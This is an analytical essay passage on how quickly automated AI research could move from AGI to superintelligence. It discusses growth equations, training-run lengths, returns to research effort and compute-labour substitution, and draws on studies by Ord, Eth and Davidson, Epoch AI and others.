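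A tenfold speed-up, however, takes a hundred times as much research labour if λ is 0.5. If λ is 0.3, even a thousand times as much labour makes research only about eight times faster. λ therefore affects both the initial speed-up and whether growth steepens afterwards. As a rough guess, Eth and Davidson suggest that full automation could cut the doubling time of efficiency from about six months to one or two months, a speed-up of three to six times.

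The exponent p matters more when the required improvement is larger. At p = 1.2, a millionfold gain takes 4.3 years without the initial speed-up, only ten months longer than a thousandfold gain. At p = 0.8, a millionfold gain takes 68 years. Uncertainty about how much improvement superintelligence requires therefore has little effect on the estimate of someone who is confident that p is well above 1, but a large effect on the estimate of someone who thinks p is below 1.

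### Steeper than exponential, but never infinite

Under the equation dA/dt = kA^p, every curve that grows faster than an exponential has a vertical asymptote. This is because the equation uses a power of A, and not all faster-than-exponential growth has one.

The roboticist Hans Moravec came close to showing this in a short note, *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (1999), which assumes that every addition to the world's knowledge multiplies the speed of computers. When humans add knowledge at a steady pace, speed grows exponentially. When computers also contribute, in proportion to their speed, the curve follows the old exponential for a long time and then goes to infinity. In his equations, once computers contribute as much as humans do, speed reaches infinity in the time it would take to double at the old human-only pace.

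Moravec considered the first assumption "surely too optimistic", because new knowledge often makes older knowledge obsolete instead of multiplying its effect. When he assumed that speed rose only in proportion to knowledge, growth was exponential. When he assumed that speed rose as the square of knowledge, growth again became infinite. He found the cases between these two hard to analyse.

Ord's main example of faster-than-exponential growth without a vertical asymptote is dA/dt = A log A. The growth rate is proportional to the logarithm of A, so each doubling of A raises it by a fixed amount, whereas at p = 1.2 each doubling raises it by 15 percent. A then grows as a double exponential, meaning its number of digits grows exponentially. If A starts at 10 and takes a year to square itself, it reaches 100 after one year, 10,000 after two and 100 million after three. After ten years it has more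 than a thousand digits, but it is finite on every date. A curve has a vertical asymptote if the total time A takes to pass through every level on the way to infinity is finite. That total is finite at p = 1.2 but infinite with A log A, because every squaring takes the same time and there are infinitely many of them.

Growth like this could occur if A were the number of AI researchers and each one's contribution rose with the logarithm of that number, because researchers learn a little from one another's results. Ord worked out this idea himself, then discovered that the inventor Ray Kurzweil had justified the same equation in the same way in a 2003 exchange with Moravec and Vernor Vinge. Kurzweil preferred it to equations with an asymptote because he could not see how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge. He also thought double-exponential growth was already visible in the long-run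 data on technology.

Kurzweil's point about a finite world is a good reason to disbelieve the infinity but not to choose A log A, because a curve with p = 1.2 could describe progress accurately for years and then stop applying as it neared some physical limit. Ord also concedes that the equation occupies a narrow range, since even slight duplication of effort or exhaustion of ideas would push growth out of it. He still thinks growth of this general kind is likely, because an asymptote is impossible if each round of self-improvement takes some minimum time.

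The distinction matters less for the length of the gap than it seems. The earlier curve with p = 1.2 reaches a thousandfold gain in 3.4 years. An A log A curve that starts at the same growth rate and at first steepens equally fast takes 3.9 years, only about six months longer. The curves differ greatly only after very large gains. When the p = 1.2 curve becomes infinite, after about four and a half years, the A log A curve has reached about 5,400 times its starting level.

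A rising growth rate is therefore weak evidence that a curve is heading for an asymptote. Ord gives the example of a measure that grows by 10 percent in one month, 20 percent in the next and 30 percent in the third. If the pattern continued, the measure would rise about 310-fold in the first year and keep accelerating, but it would never become infinite. The same three months of data could also fit a curve that does have an asymptote. Nobody can tell which kind of curve it is from finite data without assuming the form of the equation, because the answer depends on growth at levels nobody has observed yet.

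Even a real asymptote may be weak evidence about intelligence. METR, which evaluates AI systems, estimates the length of tasks that a model can complete half the time. Ord compares this to the average time that a machine runs between failures, which becomes infinite if the machine stops failing. A model that never failed at METR's kind of task would have an infinite score, but it might still be unable to learn continuously, or might need far too many examples to learn something new.

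The same caution applies to singularity dates calculated from models. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) extends Jones's model to several fields of research that speed one another up, and adds the extra research that a richer economy can pay for. In a simple simulation, AI takes over all software research and 5 percent of the work in other sectors, and a singularity follows within six years. The result matters even if the curve never reaches infinity, because very large gains come before that point. In the thousandfold example with p = 1.2, the whole gain occurs in the first three quarters of the time to the asymptote.

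## How long each round of improvement takes

The equation dA/dt = kA^p treats improvement as continuous, as if every discovery immediately made the AI researchers more productive. In practice, a discovery helps them only once it is part of a working system. Researchers find a better training method, the developer trains a model with it, and only then can the new model start looking for the next improvement. Ord compares this cycle to the feedback between a microphone and a loudspeaker. If they are 30 metres apart, the sound takes about a tenth of a second to travel back, so the volume rises in steps of that length. A smooth curve describes the volume well because the steps are so short, but a step in AI research can last months or years.

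Generation time is the time it takes to get from one improved AI system to the next, and it depends on what the improvement changes. An AI agent can take just seconds to redesign its scaffold, the software that gives a model tools and instructions. A better method of pretraining, the long first phase in which a model acquires most of its abilities, takes months to produce a better model. A successor to extreme-ultraviolet lithography, which prints the finest patterns on today's chips, could take decades to develop.

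An agent that keeps redesigning its own scaffold can complete each round in seconds, but it still runs on the same model. Ord expects the gains to run out quickly unless other parts of the system also improve.

### Fitting infinitely many rounds into a finite time

Ord proves a theorem about which series of rounds have a vertical asymptote. Let T_n be the length of the nth round and ΔA_n the amount by which A rises in it. There is an asymptote if and only if both of these hold:

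T_1 + T_2 + T_3 + … is finite

ΔA_1 + ΔA_2 + ΔA_3 + … is infinite

The proof has three cases. If the lengths of the rounds add up to infinity, only finitely many rounds can finish before any given date. Each adds a finite amount, so A is still finite on that date. If the gains add up to a finite total, A never rises by more than that total, however many rounds there are. But if infinitely many rounds finish by some date and their gains add up to infinity, A exceeds every finite level before then.

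If rounds shorten too slowly, A never becomes infinite, however large the gain per round. Ord gives two extreme cases, illustrated here with a first round of one month and A starting at 1. In one, the nth round takes 1/n months and multiplies A by 2^A. A passes 600 digits in the third month but never becomes infinite. In the other, the nth round takes 1/n^1.01 months and adds only 1/n to A. A reaches only about 66 after four years but becomes infinite in the ninth. The first case is much more worrying for anyone concerned about a short gap, although only the second has an asymptote.

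For infinitely many rounds to fit into a finite time, their lengths have to shrink slightly faster than 1/n. If the first round takes 13 weeks and the nth takes 13/n weeks, 30 rounds fit into the first year and more than 1,600 into the first two, but the total time grows without limit. If the nth takes 13/n² weeks, all the rounds together take about 21 weeks. Lengths proportional to 1/(n log n) still shrink too slowly, as do lengths proportional to 1/(n log n log log n), and adding more factors of this kind is not enough unless the last one is raised to a power above 1.

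Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, had found the same boundary in continuous equations, in a region he had been unable to solve four years earlier. The equation dx/dt = x(1 + log x), like Ord's A log A, has no asymptote, but squaring the factor in brackets produces one at t = 1. Multiplying instead by a further factor containing the logarithm of the logarithm gives a triple exponential, again without an asymptote. He wondered what the limit of this pattern might be, a function barely faster than linear yet "only infinitesimally away from triggering a singularity".

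No measurement of AI progress is precise enough to detect such a fine difference. The theorem is more useful for showing, more crudely, that there is no asymptote if generation time has any minimum. This conclusion also avoids the problem of scale that troubled Chalmers, because if A grows without limit, so does its logarithm. Two people who measure intelligence by A and by its logarithm may disagree about whether growth is faster than exponential, but they will agree about whether it has an asymptote.

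Doubling time cannot replace generation time in the theorem, because a round that doubles A in one second has the same doubling time as a round that quadruples it in two. Suppose A starts at 2 and every round takes 13 weeks and squares it. The doubling time is 13 weeks in the first round, 6.5 in the second, 3.25 in the third and about 1.6 in the fourth. It halves each round, as in Solomonoff's series, but there are still only four rounds a year, so A is 65,536 after a year and will be finite on every later date.

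### A year of doublings

Suppose instead that each round doubles algorithmic efficiency and the first takes 13 weeks. The results then depend on how the later rounds shorten.

| Length of rounds | Doublings in one year | Gain in one year | Time to a thousandfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 13 weeks | 4 | 16 times | 130 weeks |
| Halving, but never below 8 weeks | 5 | 32 times | 85 weeks |
| Halving, but never below 2 weeks | 17 | about 131,000 times | 37 weeks |
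| Halving without limit | no limit | no limit | 26 weeks |

In the last row, even infinitely many rounds would finish within 26 weeks. But for a thousandfold gain, requiring each round to last at least two weeks adds only 11 weeks compared with no minimum. Raising the minimum from two weeks to eight adds another 48. The length of the gap therefore depends mostly on how short the rounds eventually become.

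These figures are calculated as if a two-week round brings as large a gain as a 13-week one, which favors the fast cases. A shorter round may well bring less, because it leaves less time for experiments. If each two-week round raised efficiency by only 20 percent, doubling efficiency would take almost four rounds.

An obstacle's effect also depends on whether it lengthens every round by a percentage or by a fixed number of days. If every round in the last row took 50 percent longer, the series would end after 39 weeks instead of 26, and each round would still be half as long as the one before. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) argues that a lack of training data better than human experts can supply would have roughly this effect, because the handicap would be about the same at every stage. With a fixed two-week delay in every round, the total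 time would have no limit, because each new round would add at least two weeks.

### The time it takes to train a new model

Training time is the most obvious minimum on the length of each round. If every new generation needs three months of training, only four generations fit into a year, however capable the AI researchers are. This is a strong objection to a gap of months, and published training times support the three-month figure. Epoch AI lists 95 days for GPT-4, 100 for Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, 89 for Meta's Llama 3.1-405B and 90 for xAI's Grok 3. The list ends in July 2025, so it omits the newest models.

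Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (March 2025) put the usual interval between a developer's frontier models at one to two years. But release intervals are a poor guide to generation time, because a developer can release an old pretrained model with new fine-tuning (the later and usually shorter phase of training) and can use a new model for its own research before releasing it. Outsiders would learn more if developers reported their generation times directly, as Ord suggests.

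Training does not have to take three months. Grok 3 used about 17 times as much training compute as GPT-4 but took slightly less time, because its developer used far more computing power at once. Developers have mostly chosen to make runs longer as well as bigger, and Epoch AI finds that training times for the largest language models have grown by about 40 percent a year since 2020. It calculates that runs longer than about nine months are not worthwhile.

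The reasoning behind that limit also suggests that faster research would shorten training runs. A developer that starts training early has more time to train before a given date, but one that starts late can use better algorithms and chips. The longest worthwhile run is one divided by the combined growth rate of algorithmic efficiency and computing per dollar. Epoch's central estimates are that algorithms become three times as efficient each year and that chips give 1.35 times as much computing per dollar, which makes the limit 1/(ln 3 + ln 1.35) years, or 8.6 months. If algorithms improved at ten times that rate and chips at the current rate, the limit would be about 32 days. A developer that still trained for three months would finish with a model whose algorithms were badly out of date.

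Eth and Davidson make the same point without the arithmetic, and describe how a developer could shorten its training runs. Suppose training takes two months and new algorithms make it 30 times more efficient. The developer could use a factor of three to cut the run to 20 days and the remaining factor of ten to train a more capable model. If developers split the gains in a similar way for every generation, runs would keep getting shorter, and the need to retrain would delay an intelligence explosion without preventing it. Eth and Davidson leave open whether efficiency gains could keep shortening runs while producing enough new capability.

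They also list improvements that need no long training run, such as better prompts and scaffolds, short periods of fine-tuning, and direct changes to parts of an existing model. Prompts and scaffolds are already in use, but if Ord is right, they soon stop improving a model that is not itself changed. They could therefore bring some progress between training runs, but they probably could not replace the runs. Another possibility, so far purely speculative, is that AI researchers abandon machine learning for an approach that needs little or no training.

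### How much delay is left

Forethought's retraining paper, a self-described rough research note, tries to estimate the delay. Its first method adds a training step to the loop. On its central estimate, efficiency must double about five times before the pace of research doubles, which corresponds to a growth exponent p of 1.2. To double the pace of the whole loop, the developer must also halve the training time, which takes one more doubling of efficiency. With six doublings instead of five, acceleration takes about 20 percent longer. In the earlier example with p = 1.2, the thousandfold gain would take 4.1 years instead of 3.4.

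Retraining delays progress more when growth would otherwise accelerate sharply. If research doubled its pace with every doubling of efficiency, retraining would mean that each doubling of pace required two doublings of efficiency instead of one, so everything would take twice as long. Retraining therefore weakens the most extreme forecasts the most. The calculation assumes that half as much training work takes half the time, which holds only if the developer can keep spreading the work across all its chips as the runs get shorter. If it can't, the delay could be much longer.

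The second method is a simulation in which AI takes over all the research when software is already improving about ten times faster than in early 2025. Half the compute goes to finding better algorithms and half to continual retraining. The simulation measures how long the model takes to reach its asymptote.

| Efficiency doublings needed to double the pace of research | Growth exponent p | Without retraining | With retraining, if the first run takes 30 days | With retraining, if the first run takes 100 days |
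|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 1.23 | 8 months | 16 months | 27 months |
| 3 | 1.33 | 5 months | 10 months | 16 months |
| 1.5 | 1.67 | 1.3 months | 3.2 months | 4.6 months |

Retraining therefore multiplies the time by two or three in the simulation, compared with a 20 percent increase in the first method. The effect is larger because the simulation starts with long training runs even though research is already ten times faster, while the first method assumes that developers have been shortening their runs as research sped up. Forethought concludes that the simulation better fits a sudden, unexpected automation of research, and the first method a gradual one. It considers an explosion in under ten months unlikely if runs take about three months at the start, but much more plausible if they take a month or less.

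The 32-day figure is a reason to prefer the 30-day column to the 100-day one, because a developer whose algorithms were improving ten times faster would already have had good reason to shorten its training runs. Even in the 30-day column, retraining roughly doubles the time. Only the last row, where growth accelerates much more sharply than in Forethought's central estimate, gives less than ten months.

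The simulation leaves out gains that need no retraining, such as improvements in running finished models, which would make progress faster. But it also treats retraining as continuous, so its rounds can shrink towards zero, whereas Ord expects training time to reach a limit that further research can't reduce. The equal split of compute is a guess. Epoch AI found that final training runs took less than half of research compute spending at all three companies it compared, including the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai. A developer with that pattern of spending would have more compute for finding algorithms but would train each new model more slowly.

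### From human speed to machine speed

Ord thinks that if generation time has a minimum, an intelligence explosion would plausibly go through several phases. At first humans do the research and A grows exponentially at a human pace. AI systems then take over more and more of the work and the rounds get shorter, perhaps by 10 percent each time, so the growth rate climbs. This is the only phase when growth is faster than exponential. Once the rounds can't get any shorter, growth is exponential again, but at a machine pace. Finally A approaches some ceiling and levels off. The available chips, the training data or the limits of neural networks could set that ceiling well below perfect intelligence.

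At machine speed, A would grow exponentially only if each round kept raising it by the same proportion. If each round added only a fixed amount, A would grow linearly once the rounds stopped getting shorter. It would grow more slowly still if that amount shrank from round to round, as it might if ideas became harder to find.

The length of the gap depends on where AGI falls in this sequence. If rounds halve in length from 13 weeks to a minimum of two, and superintelligence needs a thousandfold gain in efficiency over AGI, the gap is 37 weeks when AGI arrives at the start of the first round. It is 20 weeks if weaker AI systems have already cut the rounds to two weeks by the time AGI arrives.

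## Whether AI research gets harder faster than AI gets better at it

Whether self-improvement speeds up or slows down depends on the return to research, which is the number of times algorithmic efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, growth in efficiency accelerates only if this return is above 1.

No AI system does all the research yet, so estimates of the return come from research done mostly by people. If efficiency and effort have both grown steadily for long enough, the return is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort, with both measured in doublings per year. If both triple every year, each doubles about 1.6 times a year and the return is 1, which is the threshold. If efficiency instead grew ninefold a year, it would double twice as often as effort and the return would be 2.

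Cunningham and colleagues measure growth in research effort by averaging the growth of three inputs (human researchers, experimental compute and inference compute), weighted by each one's share of spending. Existing estimates put annual growth at two to three times for staff at leading developers and about 3.3 times for the world's AI chips. Nobody outside the companies knows how much inference compute goes into research, so Cunningham and colleagues assume that total effort triples each year. They also take efficiency to triple, so the example above is their actual estimate.

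### Harder research in the wider economy

The best-known evidence that research gets harder comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb. It found that steady progress in fields from agriculture to semiconductors took more and more research effort. In the American economy as a whole, research effort grew by 5.15 percent a year between 1948 and 2014, while total factor productivity (how much the economy produces from a given amount of labour and capital) grew by 1.41 percent. Dividing productivity growth by the growth in research effort gives a return of about 0.27, and the paper's central estimate is about 0.32. At that rate, productivity doubles once for about every three doublings of research effort.

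Research can get harder and still have a return above 1. In computer hardware, Bloom and his co-authors found that each advance took more research than the last. Yet Eth and Davidson cite an earlier estimate by Davidson that the cost of computing halved about seven times for each doubling of cumulative spending on hardware research, and about five times for graphics chips between 2006 and 2022. They suspect that both figures are somewhat too high, but even half those returns would be well above 1.

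The figure for the whole economy is also less reliable than it looks. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) reanalysed the same data and got a similar return, about 0.25. But productivity and research effort rose so closely together, with a correlation of 0.974, that the data can hardly separate the effect of extra researchers from the effect of ideas getting harder to find. For that purpose, 67 years of figures are worth about three independent observations. The paper could not even rule out, by the usual statistical standards, that the measured research effort had no influence on productivity, and it concludes that anyone who believes there was an influence must have reasons beyond these data.

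### Chess engines and other software

Software is a closer comparison for AI. Erdil and colleagues had their best data for Stockfish, an open-source chess engine. They converted 255 measurements of its playing strength between 2013 and 2024 into gains in efficiency, and measured effort by the number of tests its developers ran each day. They estimated a return of 0.83 with a standard error of 0.15, which is too close to 1 to show that the true value is below 1. More testing seemed to bring faster progress, though developers may also have run more tests when progress looked promising.

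Simply dividing Stockfish's 55 percent annual growth in efficiency by its 23 percent annual growth in testing gives a return of 2.4, almost three times the careful estimate of 0.83. This division is reliable only once progress has settled into a pace that the growth in effort can sustain. With a return of 0.83, 23 percent growth in testing could sustain only about 19 percent growth in efficiency. Stockfish was improving much faster than that, partly because of a jump in 2020, when its developers added a neural network for judging positions. Estimates for AI made this way could be too high for the same reason.

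For four other kinds of software, Erdil and colleagues had only an average rate of improvement over the whole period, and they combined it with the number of people publishing papers in each field.

| Software | Period | Time for efficiency to double | Central estimate of the return | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image recognition | 2012–2022 | 9 months | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) | 2015–2019 | 11 months | 1.6 | 0.5 to 3.7 |
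| SAT solvers, which solve logical puzzles | 1997–2018 | 2 years | 3.5 | 1.3 to 6.9 |
| Linear programming, a method for planning and allocation | 1998–2018 | 6.3 years | 1.1 | 0.2 to 3.1 |

All four central estimates are above 1, but only the range for SAT solvers excludes 1. That estimate is weakly supported, because Erdil and colleagues inferred the doubling time from another paper's finding that better algorithms had contributed at least as much as better hardware, by assuming that hardware doubled every two years. They also warn that one observation per field is not enough to test whether their equation fits the field, and that counting researchers differently would change the results.

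Eth and Davidson rely on these estimates, especially the one for image recognition, to argue that the return for AI software is probably above 1. They also make a rough estimate for algorithms of all kinds. On large problems, the median family of algorithms became 28 percent more efficient each year, while the number of American programmers and computer science graduates grew by about 7 percent, which implies a return of 4. They advise taking this estimate with an "especially large grain of salt".

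They then adjust the return upwards for two kinds of progress that the estimates mostly leave out. Better fine-tuning and scaffolds multiply the gains from better training algorithms, which might raise the return by up to a factor of two. New capabilities, such as ChatGPT's ability to hold a useful conversation, might plausibly double it again. These adjustments bring their best guess to between 1 and 4. They then halve it to between 0.5 and 2, because compute was growing while the past gains were made.

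The middle of that final range, measured in doublings, is exactly 1. The upward adjustments are also guesses, even if they are reasonable. Without them, the same halving would reduce the estimate for image recognition from 1.4 to 0.7. Eth and Davidson make a good case that a return above 1 is a serious possibility, but a much weaker case that such a return is more likely than not once compute is fixed.

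### How fast AI algorithms are improving

Estimates for language models themselves would be more relevant than these comparisons, and they start from the rate at which algorithmic efficiency grows. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated this rate from 231 models published between 2012 and 2023. They fitted an equation relating a model's error at predicting text to its size, the amount of its training data and its publication date. Newer models outperformed older ones of the same size trained on the same amount of data, and they used the equation to convert this advantage into compute saved. The compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, so efficiency roughly tripled each year.

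The 95 percent confidence interval for the doubling time runs from 5 to 14 months. If research effort triples each year, a doubling time of 5 months implies a return of 1.5, and 14 months implies 0.5. Even within this one study, then, the return could be above or below the threshold.

Other studies widen the range further. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that efficiency gains depend on how much compute a model uses. Cunningham and colleagues summarise its results as gains of 1.5 times a year for small models and 2.5 times for the largest. They also list two estimates that cover both pretraining and later improvements such as fine-tuning. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) estimate 3.5 times a year. In *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Anson Ho, who also worked on the 2024 study, estimates 10 times a year.

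| Source | Yearly growth in efficiency | Return if effort doubles each year | Return if effort triples each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, small models | 1.5 times | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, largest models | 2.5 times | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| Ho and colleagues | 3 times | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker | 3.5 times | 1.8 | 1.1 |
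| Ho (2026) | 10 times | 3.3 | 2.1 |

Progress on individual tasks has sometimes been even faster. Eth and Davidson cite an OpenAI analysis in which training efficiency for the computer game Dota doubled every 25 days, a rate that would increase it about 25,000-fold in a year. But that analysis was rough and covered a short period, and progress on one game is weak evidence about AI research in general.

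One advantage of the higher figures in the table is that they count gains from fine-tuning and scaffolds as well as pretraining. Developers spread their staff and chips across all three, so dividing the gains in pretraining alone by the growth in total effort understates the return.

Their main weakness is the data on compute. Researchers usually estimate algorithmic progress as the improvement that growth in compute does not explain. If they underestimate a new model's training compute by half, they credit its developers with a doubling of efficiency that never happened. Cunningham and colleagues note that compute estimates for models since 2024 are uncertain, and those are the models most worth measuring.

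The estimate of efficiency growth affects the length of the gap in two ways, because faster growth means a quicker start and a higher return. The earlier example of a thousandfold gain illustrates this, assuming that effort has been tripling each year and that λ, the exponent for duplicated work, is 0.5. If efficiency is growing 2.5-fold a year when AI takes over the research, the gain takes almost 11 years. If it is growing tenfold a year, the gain takes about 17 months. A tenfold speed-up at the start would cut these times to 13 months and 7 weeks, respectively.

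This comparison probably exaggerates the difference, because the tenfold figure counts more kinds of improvement than the other figure does. If superintelligence requires a thousandfold gain in pretraining efficiency, it may require a much larger gain on a measure that also includes fine-tuning and scaffolds. A forecaster who uses a broad measure for the speed of progress should use the same measure for the remaining distance to superintelligence.

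### Better evidence

In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill argue that neither the data nor the models are good enough to settle the question. When they applied the method of counting papers to language models, their central estimate was above 1 and higher than those for image recognition and reinforcement learning. But the uncertainty was very large, and their estimates across the three fields straddle the threshold.

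They also measured effort by OpenAI's staff and spending on compute from 2022 to 2025. Staff grew by a factor of about 2.3 a year and compute by about 3.7, and they gave compute two thirds of the weight. Effort by this measure grew by a factor of about 3.2 a year while efficiency tripled, so the return is just under 1. A simple correction for fixed compute divides all their estimates by three, which puts every one below the threshold.

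Both measures of effort leave out people who contributed. Language models use residual connections, which let information skip some of a network's layers. That idea owes much to research on image recognition, which a count of papers about language leaves out. OpenAI's staff and chips are an even narrower measure, since the company also learns from academic research. Ho and Whitfill suspect that academic effort has grown more slowly than effort at the companies. If so, including academic effort would lower the growth rate of effort and raise the estimated return.

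The efficiency data give only an average rate over several years, so Ho and Whitfill had to assume steady progress. Progress may have sped up with the arrival of models that reason at length before answering, and an average would hide that. Ho and colleagues looked for changes of pace in their own data and found no strong evidence of a drastic speed-up, but they had too few models to detect a smaller one. If progress was steady, the simple division is less likely to be as wrong for language models as it was for Stockfish.

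Jones's equation may also be the wrong one to use. He devised it for economies in which research effort and productivity grow by a few percent a year, whereas an intelligence explosion could multiply research effort by orders of magnitude within a few years. The equation also leaves out gains in the quality of researchers, and Ho and Whitfill point out that even infinitely many copies of GPT-2, a weak language model from 2019, would arguably have little effect on the world. Nobody knows how many ordinary researchers a cleverer one is worth, and the answer could raise or lower the return.

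They propose experiments to replace some of these assumptions with measurements:

- Train models with old and new algorithms on old and new data, to find out how much of the past progress came from better data.
- Give researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and compare how many useful algorithms they discover.
- Test whether algorithms that work in small training runs also work in large ones.

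The second experiment seems the most useful for estimating the return, because it would show how much progress researchers can make without getting more chips. Historical data cannot easily show this, since staff, compute and efficiency all grew together. Few organisations could run the third experiment properly, because testing an algorithm at the largest scale takes as much compute as training a leading model. Ho and Whitfill doubt that experiments will settle the matter, but think researchers would now learn more from them than from further analysis of the same data.

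### Easy gains and later ones

Using a single number for the return assumes that research gets harder at a regular rate. In *An apple-picking model of AI R&D* (2026), Tom Cunningham and Manish Shetty instead model AI agents as quickly taking the easy gains, like pickers taking the lowest apples, and then stalling. Cunningham and colleagues say people have widely observed this pattern when agents work on algorithms by themselves.

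Suppose a training program has a hundred possible improvements and an agent can find the thirty easiest in a week. A developer that measured progress during that week would estimate a very high return on research effort. In the second week, a thousand more copies of the agent would find nothing, because the other seventy require an ability the agent lacks.

The loop can continue after a stall of this kind. The first thirty improvements might help the developer train a better model, which could then find another forty. The loop continues as long as each generation of AI can find enough improvements to produce a more capable one. A developer who measures only how quickly agents collect the easy gains cannot tell whether the loop will continue.

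Progress can also stall if AI improves only some parts of the process. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of kernels, the low-level programs that carry out a model's calculations on a chip. If kernels run at half the chip's maximum speed, even a perfect engineer can only double their speed. Similarly, if two steps of training each use half the compute, cutting one step's compute to zero only doubles the efficiency of the whole.

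They expect AI to help most with work whose results are cheap to check, such as making a finished model run faster, and less with new architectures (the basic designs of neural networks), which are expensive to test. Yet *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes 72 percent of the gains it measured, on a logarithmic scale and at 2023 levels of compute, to one change of architecture, the replacement of the older LSTM with the transformer, which today's language models use. If both are right, AI may at first help least with the kind of discovery that has produced the largest gains.

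Ho and colleagues attribute a smaller share of the gains to the transformer, about a fifth over nine years, but that is still almost two years of ordinary progress from a single idea. With jumps of this size, the measured return depends heavily on the dates chosen. A period that includes the transformer will show a higher return than one between two such discoveries.

Ord's warning about growth curves therefore also applies to the return, because measurements over a short range cannot show what happens at levels nobody has reached. Eth and Davidson agree that the return cannot stay above 1 forever, since a fixed set of chips must have some maximum capability, at which the return is zero. They see no reason why this maximum should be only slightly above human level, but they do not know how quickly the return would fall as AI approaches it. They also suggest that the earlier AI takes over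 the research, the more likely the return is to still be above 1 when it does.

Forecasting the gap requires only the return on research between AGI and superintelligence. If superintelligence takes a thousandfold gain in efficiency over AGI, that is about ten doublings. Cumulative research would have to reach about 27 times its level at AGI if the return is 2.1, or about 4,000 times if it is 0.83.

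Gains of this size may have happened before. If the trend Ho and colleagues estimated held from 2014 to 2023, pretraining algorithms became about 22,000 times more efficient over that period, although the researchers never observed so large a gain directly. But developers also increased training compute about a millionfold in those years.

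## Whether limited compute and data would slow the loop

While algorithms were improving at these rates, researchers had more chips to experiment with every year. In an intelligence explosion driven by software alone, the number of chips would stay the same. Eth and Davidson estimated in 2025 that the computing power needed to train a leading model could then run hundreds of thousands of copies of it, and they expected that number to reach many millions within a few years. A developer could therefore gain a million AI researchers quite suddenly, but they would have to share the chips its human staff had used before. Each would get very little compute for experiments, and running the AI researchers would leave fewer chips for experiments overall.

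A million automated researchers who can run very few experiments might achieve little more than a thousand could. But they might also choose and design their experiments so well that they need far fewer.

### Substitutes and complements

Two inputs are substitutes if plenty of one can make up for a shortage of the other, and complements if it can't. Gas and electricity are substitutes for heating a house. Lorries and drivers are complements, since a haulage firm with ten lorries gains nothing from its eleventh driver on a shift. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, and often use a formula called the constant-elasticity production function:

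F = (γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

Here F is research effort, K is experimental compute, L is research labour, and γ is the weight on compute, between 0 and 1. Compute and labour are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. When σ equals 1, the formula becomes K^γ L^(1−γ).

Suppose K, L and F all start at 1, γ is one half, and AI then raises research labour to 1,000 while experimental compute stays at 1. If σ is 0.5, research effort rises to 1/(0.5 + 0.5/1000), which is just under 2. If σ is 2, it rises to (0.5 + 0.5√1000)², or about 266.

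| σ | Research effort with 1,000 times the labour | Limit with unlimited labour | Speed of progress if λ is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times | 2 times | 1.4 times |
| 0.8 | 8 times | 16 times | 2.9 times |
| 1 | 32 times | none | 5.6 times |
| 2 | 266 times | none | 16 times |

These differences greatly affect the length of the gap. Suppose again that efficiency was tripling every year before AI took over the research, that superintelligence requires a thousandfold gain, and that λ is 0.5 and β is 0.2. The gain takes about two months if σ is 2 and almost ten years if σ is 0.5. In the slow case, research barely speeds up at the start, and running more AI researchers later adds almost nothing.

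Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, derive the conditions under which growth keeps accelerating on fixed compute. If σ is above 1, the familiar condition applies and λ must exceed β. If σ is exactly 1, (1−γ)λ must exceed β, where γ is the weight on compute. A weight of two thirds therefore divides the return to research by three, the same correction for fixed compute that Ho and Whitfill made.

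If σ is below 1, research effort has a ceiling. Growth can then accelerate indefinitely only if β is negative, meaning each discovery makes the next one easier. If β were negative, a fixed team of human researchers could also cause an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible. But a σ slightly below 1 would still allow a fast start. In the table, a σ of 0.8 gives eight times as much research effort.

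### What AI companies' spending shows

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. If a company can easily replace labour with compute, it should buy much more compute per employee when wages rise relative to the price of compute. Their data on staff numbers, wages, chip rental prices and training compute gave them 27 observations, each covering one company in one year.

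Their first model treats experimental compute as a plain quantity and gives a σ of 2.58. At that value, research labour and compute would be strong substitutes: if labour became twice as expensive relative to compute, a company would use about six times as much compute per employee.

The second model assumes that researchers need experiments close in size to the latest models. It therefore divides experimental compute by the compute of a full training run, so a company whose models become ten times bigger needs ten times the compute to run the same number of useful experiments. Its estimate of σ is −0.10. In theory σ cannot be negative, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would make labour and experiments perfect complements. The two models' estimates differ because compute became much cheaper relative to wages, while the price of a frontier-sized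 experiment rose faster than wages.

Neither result is strong. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for experimental compute, so they took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company and year. In the second model, this assumption fixes the number of frontier-sized experiments, and they accept that the estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio changed. The first model is also sensitive to the data. When they calculated compute prices another way, σ fell below the threshold, to 0.89. Companies may also have bought more compute mainly because they found that bigger models worked better, in which case their purchases would be weak evidence of how well compute replaces staff.

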